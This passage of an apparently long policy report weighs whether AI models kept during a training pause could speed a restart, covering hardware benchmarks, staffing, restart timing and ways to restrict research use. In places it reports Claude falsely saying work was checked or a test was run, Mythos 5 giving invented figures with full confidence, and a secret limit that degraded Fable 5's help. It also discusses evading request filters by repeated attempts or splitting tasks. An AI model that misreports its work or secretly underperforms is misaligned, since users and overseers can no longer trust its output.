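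The two Claude models kept their relative speed. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new storage in 15 of its 18 final programs, compared with one of 18 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On one matrix multiplication, Opus 4.8 reached 94% of the expert's speed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 5%. Both programs gave correct answers, so a user who knew little about the chip might not realise that DeepSeek's could be made almost twenty times faster.

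### What manuals, compilers and test machines recover

The obvious remedy is to give a model the current documentation, compiler and machine for running code that a newly hired engineer would get. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao et al., 2026) covers part of this approach on six chip platforms. The agents in the study could test and revise their code, which they wrote in Triton, a programming language whose compiler handles many of the differences between chips. The table compares their results with those from the other studies.

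| Test | Source | Before | After | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on named library versions | Misra and colleagues | 48.5% | 58.5% | Documentation |
| GPT-4.1 on named library versions | Misra and colleagues | 48.5% | 63.4% | Error messages from a test |
| 11 models on recent library changes | Ashik and colleagues | 42.6% | 66.4% | Full documentation as well as a short note |
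| GPT-5.2 on Ascend kernels | Zheng and colleagues | 11.0% | 83.0% | Documentation, testing and notes on earlier attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on six platforms | Zang and colleagues | 37–46% | 83–96% | Working as an agent with test results |

GPT-5.2 solved 11% of the Ascend tasks when it made up to 30 separate attempts at each. Revising its code after each error raised this to 22%, and OpenAI's Codex agent software reached 46%. Zheng and colleagues reached 83% with a system that also saved successes, failures and advice, and learned which of these notes were useful. The system did not change the model's weights, so it might remain legal during a pause that banned further training.

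On the simpler tasks, that system reached 90% on Ascend, close to GPT-5.2's 92% on Nvidia. It closed 97% of the original gap on these tasks and 84% on the harder ones. The comparison favors the system because GPT-5.2 had only four attempts at each Nvidia task. The system also needed a good model. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of GPT-5.2, it solved only 9.5% of all the Ascend tasks.

A compiler is much less useful without a test machine. *NPUEval* (2025) points out that an agent can compile code for AMD's AI chip on an ordinary computer, which would help a team still waiting for hardware. But on the harder Ascend tasks, after the code was revised in response to errors, 55% of GPT-5.2's kernels compiled and only 3% gave the right answers.

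Poor manuals also limit what agents can do. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three AI chips with unfamiliar instructions, giving them documentation, a syntax checker and test results. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 56% of tasks for the PLENA chip, 47% for Google's Coral and 17% for AMD's chip. Nie and colleagues partly blame documentation, since PLENA's instruction manual was more than three times as long as AMD's. Coral's manual was short too, but Coral builds on RISC-V, a public design that was probably in the models' training data. None of the models wrote a working transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, for either of the two chips they tried it on.

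A single gap in a system's instructions can stop a kernel from working. *AscendCraft* (2026) describes a system that first plans each Ascend kernel in a simpler language. The system got 90.4% of 52 kernels right, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 writing them directly. The one kernel that did not compile used true-or-false values, which the system's instructions did not fully cover.

Some chip makers may refuse to share the information. Two of the six platforms in Zang and colleagues' study are anonymous because of commercial agreements. A lawful restart project could negotiate for a manual, while a violator might have to steal it or work out the chip's behaviour by experiment.

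Agents do not always use documentation as intended. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the SME2 documentation, its average speed rose from 8% to 13% of the expert's. The agent had mostly gone back to older processor instructions that it could use correctly. A list of common mistakes raised the figure to 17% but made 5 of the 20 kernels worse.

An agent may also stop too early because it has no information about how fast a program could be. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a hiring test that Anthropic built around a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4.5 made good progress and then stopped, treating the speed of the chip's memory as the limit. After Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way around that limit and matched the best human result for two hours' work. Hume then replaced the test with puzzles that used a tiny, unusual set of instructions.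 Opus 4.5 failed the first one he gave it, and his colleagues could still beat it on the others.

A calculated speed limit could give an agent the kind of hint that Hume gave. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, calculate one for each test on an Ascend chip, whose processing groups each have six kinds of unit that work at the same time:

shortest possible time = min over δ of [max over *k* of *t*ₖ(δ)]

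Here δ is a way of organising the program, and *t*ₖ(δ) is the time that unit *k* needs for its share of the work. A program cannot finish before its busiest unit does, so the limit comes from the arrangement that gives the busiest unit the least to do. Real programs may never reach this limit, but when a program is much slower than the limit, the agent has reason to keep looking for a faster one.

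Gao and colleagues also supply a written specification, a machine-readable description, test cases and a correct reference program for every operation. If chip makers published packages like this during a pause, a retained model would have much of what it needs to learn a new chip.

### Three ten-year pauses

Suppose a pause begins in January 2027 and the best retained model's knowledge stops in July 2026. How much the cutoff matters by January 2037 depends on what happens to chips and software in the meantime.

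| | Everything freezes | Chips advance for other uses | Chips wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Factories keep making the same chips, and software stays the same | New chips and software appear, but nobody trains large models on them | Nobody makes replacements, and software stays the same |
| Age gap in 2037 | Six months | Ten and a half years | Six months |
| Typical mistakes | Confusing old versions | Using removed functions and old chip instructions | Confusing old versions |
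| Best remedy | An archive of the final manuals and code | Current manuals, compilers and test machines | Spare parts |
| What runs short first | Neither machines nor knowledge of them | Knowledge of the new machines | Working machines |

If all software stopped changing, the model would be no further behind in 2037 than in 2027, and an archive of the last manuals and code would fill the six-month gap. A worldwide freeze is unlikely, since even old software needs security fixes, but a laboratory could freeze its own copy by saving every program and library its pipeline needs and running them on an isolated network.

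The cutoff matters most if chips keep advancing for phones, games, science and running existing models. With a new generation every two years, the restart team would be using chips five generations newer than any described in the model's training data. Some of those changes might be as easy as the move to SVE2, but at least one would probably be as awkward as SME2.

The model's general knowledge would still help. Before turning to puzzles, Hume tried to make his test harder by using one of the trickier optimisations he had done at Anthropic, which involved rearranging data on a chip. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it. Engineers had faced the same problem on many kinds of chip, so the model had many related examples to draw on.

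An industry that was still designing chips would also have engineers, manuals and compilers. With a good compiler, supporting a new chip takes fairly little extra work. Using Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, Zang and colleagues needed about nine hours of work for 110 operations on Nvidia's chip and up to 18 hours on the others. The speed of the agent's kernels was less reliable, and on one anonymous platform they ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing software.

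Training on thousands of the new chips would be harder to learn, because nobody would have done it. Manuals written for other uses might contain little about training at that scale, and a test on one chip would not reveal faults in the connections between many. The agent that wrote ForgeTrain did well on Huawei's chips, but it had a working program to copy. Further training could update the model if the pause allowed it.

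If chips wear out and nobody replaces them, the model's knowledge of them stays correct until the last one fails. There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last, because companies have used them in large numbers for only a few years. Cloud companies usually spread a server's cost over about five or six years in their accounts, but they often retire machines because newer ones are cheaper to run.

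Meta's record of training Llama 3 gives a rough idea of failure rates. Hardware faults caused about 327 of its interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, which works out over a year as

(327 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) = 0.135

or 13.5 hardware interruptions for every 100 chips. Some of these came from other parts, such as cables, and many of the affected chips probably worked again after a restart or repair. The share of new chips that fail for good each year is therefore likely to be much lower, but it could rise as they age. The table shows what different rates would do to a cluster of Meta's size.

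| Chips lost for good each year | Chips left after ten years |
|---|---|
| 3% | 12,100 |
| 5% | 9,800 |
| 13.5% | 3,800 |
| 5% for five years, then 25% | 3,000 |

The usable cluster could shrink faster than this, because working chips are useless without power supplies, cooling and network switches. If 5% of chips failed each year, a 72-chip rack like Microsoft's would on average use up its eight spares in just over two years.

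Faults would also waste more of the remaining chips' time. Meta's run stopped every three hours. If each stop lasted 15 minutes, the run would lose about 8% of its time. At three times the failure rate, it would lose about 25%.

The team would therefore run short of machines before its model's knowledge of them became a problem. It would first lose the ability to do large training runs, but it could keep using the model for longer because running it takes far fewer chips. Leaving some chips switched off would probably slow their wear, though parts such as capacitors and coolant seals can deteriorate without use. If factories later restarted with a different chip design, the model would have to learn the new chips.

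### Keeping the model in working order

Storing the weights is cheap, but somebody has to check them for damage. They can use a checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if the file does. A checksum cannot repair a damaged copy, so the laboratory needs other copies in other places.

Regular checks make a laboratory much less likely to lose every copy of a model. Suppose it keeps three copies, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in any year. If nobody checks them for ten years, the chance of losing all three is (1 − 0.95^10)^3, or about 6.5%. If staff check them every year and replace any that have failed, the chance over the decade is about 0.12%. The laboratory could still lose every copy at once through a fire, an order to delete the files or the loss of a shared encryption key.

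The archive also needs the files and software that make the weights usable. These include the tokenizer (which converts text into the numbers the model processes), the model's design, the program that runs it, the drivers for its chips and the tools it uses as an agent. Software that downloads a library or checks a licence when it starts may stop working if the company behind it closes. The best check is to install everything on an empty machine with no internet connection, run the model, and compare its answers with saved ones.

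If the old chips are failing, someone will have to move the model to new ones. Agents can do some of this work. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite kernels for two small language models in llama.cpp, a program that can run models on ordinary processors. The models then processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy. But llama.cpp already worked on the processor they used, so the agent only had to improve it.

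Zang and colleagues also gave agents the harder task of writing kernels from scratch for 50 operations from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Even on an Nvidia chip, the best agent succeeded on only 68% of the operations. Four combinations of model and agent software all failed on the same 13, some of which large models depend on.

A retained model also has to be running somewhere before it can help move itself to a new chip, so a laboratory should keep a few old machines working until the model gives the same answers on the new ones. The laboratory could also keep a version that runs on ordinary processors, which would be very slow for a large model but would not depend on any AI chip.

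## The chips, people and time needed to use a retained model

To use a retained model, somebody has to load it onto chips, give it work and check the results. For anyone who could afford to train a new model, getting the chips is easier than finding people who can direct the work. How much time those people save by using the model depends mostly on the parts of the work that models cannot speed up.

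### Loading and running the model

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the chips' fast memory. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5, or 13 chips

Thirteen chips would leave 40 gigabytes for everything else, including the text each agent is working on, so an engineer would more likely use 16. Storing each weight in half a byte would lower the minimum to seven chips but could make the model slightly worse. At two bytes per weight, the minimum would be 25 chips.

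Running many agents at once takes more chips. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token, at two operations each, a thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second need

1,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^16 operations per second

An H100 can do almost 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but while generating text it spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If it reaches 10% of its peak, the thousand agents need about 100 chips.

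That figure covers only writing, but agents also read code, logs and manuals. Reading a token takes less chip time than writing one because chips can process many input tokens together. If each agent reads ten new tokens for every one it writes, and the chips reach 40% of their peak while reading, the thousand agents need about 250 more chips.

Anyone with enough chips to train a frontier model can easily run one. Meta, for example, used 16,384 chips to train Llama 3. The number of chips needed to run a model matters more to somebody preparing in secret, who would want to stay below the size at which a pause agreement requires chips to be registered. Scher and colleagues' proposal would cover any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s could load the trillion-weight model and run about 160 agents that only write, or about 45 that also read. Two other proposals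 listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would start regulating clusters at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at peak speed.

The agents would also need chips for their experiments. PostTrainBench gave each agent one H100 for ten hours, and ForgeTrain's agent tested its software on at least eight. A hidden team with 16 chips would have to either find more or stop running the model while testing what it had written.

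### Who has to direct it

At 50 tokens a second, one agent writes about 4.3 million tokens a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through roughly 160,000 tokens, so keeping up with a single agent would take about 27 readers. Nobody needs to read everything, because much of it is intermediate reasoning and tests can check a lot of the code. But a thousand agents would produce far more than any team could review, so people would have to know what was worth checking.

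Anthropic has found that getting the best scientific work from its models still takes considerable knowledge of the science, skill with language models and often several attempts. Performance falls quickly when people steer a model badly. This is the company's own judgment, and it was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for deciding that Mythos 5 had not reached a danger threshold in biology, but the company's tests also support it. In a trial about chemical weapons, seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. People with more expertise got more out of the model, but even those without specialist knowledge did significantly better than the three without it.

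Participants in the chemical tests also found that Mythos 5 gave calculated quantities with the same confidence whether it had a source for them, had estimated them between known values or had invented them. They could tell the difference only by recalculating the quantities. A restart team would have the same trouble with a suggested learning rate, which might come from a published run or be invented. The team could test the rate on a small model, but only if someone thought to do so.

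Evidence from many more people suggests that users need competence more than mastery. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also rated each person's expertise in the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at specifying the rules a Python accounting script must enforce.

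| | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. These rates compare sessions of the same kind and estimated value, but they could still exaggerate the effect of expertise, because Claude judged both expertise and outcome from the same record, and a session that goes badly can make its user look like a beginner. But most coding tasks give quick feedback, so experience may matter more in a training run that goes wrong slowly.

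A user can sometimes catch a model's error without knowing the right answer, by noticing that the model's answer does not make sense. While investigating the failed software release at Anthropic, Claude acknowledged that the user's doubts had caught a real error for the third time in the same review. When another user asked for proof of a security flaw, Claude found that it had never run the test. Both users knew enough about the system to find Claude's explanation odd.

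Directing many agents also takes skill. When one of Anthropic's engineers had Claude translate a set of safety tests, Claude overwrote a change that another Claude session had made to the same code. It also said the finished work had been checked, although the code had changed since the last run, and the engineer had to press it to run the final version. Nobody could watch for every such collision among a thousand agents, so somebody would have to design a process that prevented them.

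A restart team would need people for at least four jobs.

| Job | What the person must be able to do | Where to learn it during a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Planning experiments | Decide what counts as success, and notice when a score no longer measures it | Small, lawful training runs |
| Operating the cluster | Tell a faulty network from faulty code | Data centres that serve existing models, though they teach only part of it |
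| Managing agents | Divide the work, prevent collisions and ask for evidence | Almost any software project |
| Supervising the large run | Decide whether to continue, repair or stop | Records of old runs, but no lawful practice |

One person could do several of these jobs in a small project. Anthropic used teams of two in its plant disease exercise and added a third person, who knew about operations, for another biological trial. None of the five teams in that trial produced a plan without critical gaps, even with a good model.

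A large training run needs more people partly because it runs day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes at least 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or five with holidays. Two posts, one for the cluster and one for the run, would take ten. Others would have to prepare data, design tests and do the post-training. A few dozen people seems a reasonable guess for a frontier restart, not counting the data centre's technicians. Thomson Reuters needed up to three dozen just to build a legal and tax model from existing weights, though it had less help from AI than a restart team would have.

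Not everyone on the team would have to be a veteran. A programmer who spent a year or two training small models during the pause could probably get past the novice stage, where the returns to expertise are largest. The team would have the most trouble finding somebody to supervise the large run, and should probably look for people who had supervised large runs before the pause, even if they had forgotten the details.

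### How much models speed up Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is METR's account of eleven weeks it spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR had access to scores for unreleased models and to figures on training computation, staffing and AI use, and it interviewed roughly fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and could remove any non-public information from the published account.

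METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, so the estimate applies to tasks that somebody can specify and grade. How far it applies to open-ended work is uncertain.

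The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of METR's team still thought progress had roughly doubled, partly because of evidence it could not publish.

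METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the most important. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also concluded that AI still needs human help to contribute much to the parts of training that matter most.

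Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful for estimating the speed of a restart, because it might show how much the gain depended on experienced staff and plenty of chips for experiments.

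Published figures can also lag behind the models in use. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less sure of this in the private version, and METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators, according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a pause had begun that summer, outsiders would probably have underestimated how much the retained models could help.

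### From a busy laboratory to an empty one

People at Anthropic report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic also reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

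A tenfold gain for each researcher could still be consistent with overall progress that has only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why. Models improve through better methods as well as more training computation. Suppose the two normally contribute *m* and *c* to progress each year. If *c* stays the same, doubling the total means that methods must improve faster by a factor of

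(2(*m* + *c*) − *c*) / *m* = 2 + *c*/*m*

The factor is 3 if both normally contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contribute twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Better methods take chips for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

speed of progress in methods = √(labour × chips for experiments)

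If AI speeds up only labour, that labour has to go 4 to 9 times faster for methods to improve 2 to 3 times faster. Cotra thinks the required labour speedup may now be about 10 times, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more work. These estimates are rough, but they make a tenfold speedup plausible for the work that models can help with.

By the same equation, a laboratory that kept its models but only a tenth of its labour and a quarter of its chips for experiments would improve its methods at √(0.1 × 0.25), or about 16%, of its original speed. This estimate is probably a little low, since a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. But it also leaves out the loss of skill, and the people who remained might be much worse at choosing experiments than those who had left.

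METR's figure compares two periods at Anthropic, and experienced people directed the work in both. A restart team would not have those people and would have a fixed set of models, whereas Anthropic's staff got better ones during the year.

A restart would be easier than Anthropic's work in some ways. The restart team would mostly be recovering old methods rather than trying to discover new ones, as Anthropic is, and could check its work against old code and records if somebody had kept them. The team might also gain more from a model than experienced engineers do, because without one it could spend months learning what they already know. METR's figure therefore doesn't show whether models would speed up a restart more or less than they speed up Anthropic's work.

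### Estimating the time to restart

A simple formula shows which uncertainties matter most. Let *T* be the time a team would need to recover its know-how without AI, *s* the share of that time that models can speed up, and *a* how many times faster they make it. The new time is

*T*′ = *T*(1 − *s* + *s*/*a*)

This is Amdahl's law, written for time instead of speed. Suppose recovery would take 18 months, and models make 70% of it ten times faster. Then

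*T*′ = 18 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 6.7 months

Even with infinitely fast models, recovery would take 18 × 0.3 = 5.4 months. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for a restart. The table holds the 18 months fixed and varies the other two inputs.

| Speedup on the work models can do | Models can speed up 50% | Models can speed up 70% | Models can speed up 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
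| 3 times | 12.0 months | 9.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 10 times | 9.9 months | 6.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 30 times | 9.3 months | 5.8 months | 2.3 months |
| No limit | 9.0 months | 5.4 months | 1.8 months |

Once models speed up their share of the work tenfold, increasing that share saves more time than making them faster. Raising it from 70% to 90% saves another 3.2 months, while making the models infinitely fast at a 70% share saves only 1.3. A laboratory that wanted to restart quickly would therefore do better to save records of its large runs, so that models could help with more of the work, than to pay for more agents.

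Applying METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup to the whole 18-month recovery would shorten it to 9.5 months. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would give 6.2 to 16.4 months. The formula gives a 1.9-fold speedup if models do about 53% of the work ten times faster. Models could plausibly do a larger share when recovering old methods, but a shortage of people who can direct them would lower that share.

The formula also assumes that the work succeeds. If each attempt at a large run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the team should expect *p*/(1 − *p*) failed attempts before one works. If an attempt takes six weeks and half of attempts fail, the team loses an average of six weeks. If a fifth fail, it loses about eleven days on average. Experienced supervisors could reduce the loss by stopping a bad run early.

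Retained models save less time if the team also has to wait for chips, because the delay depends on which takes longer, getting the chips or the know-how. The delays below use the illustrative inputs.

| Time to assemble the chips | Delay without models | Delay with models | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the team has them | 18 months | 6.7 months | 11.3 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
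| 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | None |
| 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | None |

If assembling the chips takes 12 months, models save only 6 months overall, even though they shorten the recovery of know-how by 11.3 months. Faster models would not help, because the team would still have to wait for the chips after it finished learning.

The saving could be smaller still, because some of the learning needs the whole cluster. Suppose the team spends four of the 18 months finding faults that appear only at full scale, and models cannot speed up this work. Without models, the team spends 14 months on everything else, by which time the chips are ready, and finishes at month 18. With models, it completes the other work in 2.7 months but has to wait until month 12 for the chips, so it finishes at month 16, saving two months. A team that received its chips gradually could start looking for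 some of these faults earlier and save more.

The time that models could save depends largely on how many people each party has kept. A government that quietly kept an experienced team together might need only three months to recover its know-how, and models could save it about two of those months. A party that had kept its chips but lost its people would have much more to gain, but fewer people who could direct the models. If that reduced the share of the work that models could speed up from 70% to 50%, an 18-month recovery would take 9.9 months instead of 6.7.

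## Restricting AI research by retained models

Retained models can speed up a restart only if people can use them for AI research. A pause agreement could try to prevent such use in several ways, from filtering requests to destroying the weights.

| Measure | Who applies it | How others could check | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests | Whoever runs the model for others | Send test requests and audit the logs | Blocks some ordinary coding and safety research | Much AI research looks like ordinary programming |
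| Limiting access | The company or a licensing body | Audit the list of users and what they do | Shuts out independent researchers | Approved users and the company's own staff |
| Removing knowledge | The developer | Test what the model can relearn | Can damage related skills | The model can read what it no longer remembers |
| Supervised custody | An international agency or several governments | Inspect the site and the deposited copy | A secure site, and fewer uses for the model | Copies that somebody made earlier |
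| Destruction | The owner, while inspectors watch | Confirm that the owner erased every known copy | Nobody can undo it | Hidden copies and open-weight models |

Filters and account requirements work only if users have to access the model through someone else's servers, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without either.

### What MIRI's draft treaty covers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in November 2025, six months before the release of ForgeTrain. The treaty would limit training, restrict research into better training methods, and have governments monitor any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100 chips.

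A group could therefore keep 16 H100s without telling anyone. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second and reach the treaty's limits in the times below.

| Limit | What it applies to | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training without approval | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training | 5 years |

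The limit on cluster size would make a secret run above 10^24 FLOP very slow, but it would do little to enforce the two lower limits. Research into training methods can take far less computation than even those lower limits, as it did in PostTrainBench and Prime Intellect's speedrun.

Agents would also make the research restrictions harder to enforce. Inspectors can interview human researchers, but a model's research exists mainly as requests, code and results on a server. At a monitored site, inspectors might detect from the pattern of computation that the chips were running a model rather than training one. But to find out whether the model was designing a better training method, they would have to read its work or run a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) on it. Many companies would object to either, because the records of that work would also contain their trade secrets.

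Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would need controls on inference if models could automate much of AI development. Somebody would have to decide when models had reached that point. Anthropic already makes a similar decision about its own models, using a threshold for AI that can fully automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. In June 2026, it decided that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. In November, it decided the same about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes that second decision, citing METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at the company. A company that sells access to a model has an obvious incentive to find it below the threshold, so a pause agreement would need somebody else to decide.

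### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic has already tried to stop the public from using a model for frontier AI research. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. The system card for the two models described a new limit on requests about frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for distributed training (training spread over many machines) and designing AI chips.

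*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of the limit. Fable 5 would help less effectively with AI research, and Anthropic would not tell the user. To limit the help, the company could change the user's prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push them in a chosen direction) or fine-tune a small number of weights. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

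Anthropic treated other sensitive subjects differently. If a user asked about cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

Many researchers objected to the secrecy. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on AI model development, calls a model that becomes less capable without telling the user "categorically misaligned". It also asks why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *Pris en flagrant délit, Anthropic avoue avoir secrètement dégradé les performances* that researchers called the limit sabotage and that Anthropic admitted it had made the wrong choice.

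One practical problem was that if Fable 5 wrote a slow training script, an engineer could not tell whether the task was too hard for the model or Anthropic had limited its help. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on such tasks would have measured the limit along with the model's ability.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's revised system card, dated 11 June, app users get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have another model answer instead.

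Anthropic's motive is still disputed. Its stated aim is to avoid helping developers with weaker safeguards, but Interconnects attributes the hidden limit more to protecting the company's lead. A heading in Anthropic's revised system card uses the phrase "competitive use safeguards". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the company may have both motives and that both are legitimate. During a pause, rivals would have good reason to distrust a filter that one of them had designed, even if it worked.

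A secret limit has one advantage for enforcement. A violator who gets a refusal knows to rephrase the request or try another model, whereas one who gets poor code may lose weeks. But the filter would do the same harm to anyone it flagged by mistake, including people working on a lawful restart.

The visible fallback is also a weak barrier, because Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts in TasteVal, and even the older Opus 4.6 could write fast pretraining software. Opus 4.8 may be an acceptable substitute when the aim is only to keep Anthropic's best model from its competitors, as Anthropic's was. A filter used to enforce a pause would have to refuse the request or pass it to a much weaker model.

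### The limits on Fable 5.2

The limits Anthropic has described for later versions of Fable mainly concern cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In November 2026 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes the difference between them to Fable's "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Mowshowitz also describes biology and cybersecurity as the main differences. Organisations with a beneficial use in either field can apply for Mythos.

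*Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted limiting some of the new models' capabilities. That admission alone does not show that the limits cover AI research.

It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 still has Fable 5's safeguard against AI research. Anthropic's short comparison of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 doesn't mention it, but that is weak evidence that the company removed it. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 didn't mention it either, describing only the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Users learned about the safeguard from the system card.

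### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government soon took a more drastic step. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, documentation from the software vendor Bike4Mind, reports that Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after launch, because of a US export-control directive. A jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) had prompted the controls, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The models were available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

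The order was therefore reportedly prompted by the jailbreak, rather than by Anthropic's concern about AI research. It is still a useful precedent for a pause, because it suggests that a government can get a company to withdraw a model within days if the company controls every running copy. The same order would not have removed downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

A filter that works 99% of the time may also be too weak if people can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

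1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

A company can lower this chance by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. Doing this is harder with a government that can open many accounts under different names.

### Telling AI research from other programming

Even a very accurate filter would produce many false alarms, because few requests concern frontier training. Suppose that 0.03% of requests do, and that the filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would catch 297 of the 300 that concern frontier training and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Only about 23% of the flagged requests would therefore concern frontier training.

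Anthropic accepted some false alarms from Fable 5's safeguards so that it could release the model sooner. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

False alarms are hard to avoid because AI research and ordinary programming use many of the same skills. An engineer who runs a weather model on thousands of chips needs fast matrix multiplication, reliable networks and a way to recover from broken machines, just as one training an AI model does. Amazon's agents wrote training scripts for book recommendations, and many pauses would still allow that work. A violator could also divide a training pipeline into small pieces, most of which would look harmless on their own.

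Filtering whole projects would work better than filtering single requests. A company could review all of an account's requests over a month, the code uploaded and the number of chips in use. Anthropic expected fewer than 0.1% of organisations to make the requests it wanted to limit, so a company could ask the few customers with suspicious patterns to explain their work. The company would have to keep customers' data for longer and read more of it.

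Inspectors could test a filter by sending it real requests from past training projects, mixed with similar requests from other kinds of programming. They would also need access to the running service, because a company could show them one filter and use another. For open-weight models, an agreement could require cloud companies to filter requests to the copies they host, but filtering would be hard to enforce for copies on private machines.

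### Limiting who may use the models

Companies already reserve some models for vetted users. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic was planning a standard programme to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. By November, Anthropic had separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

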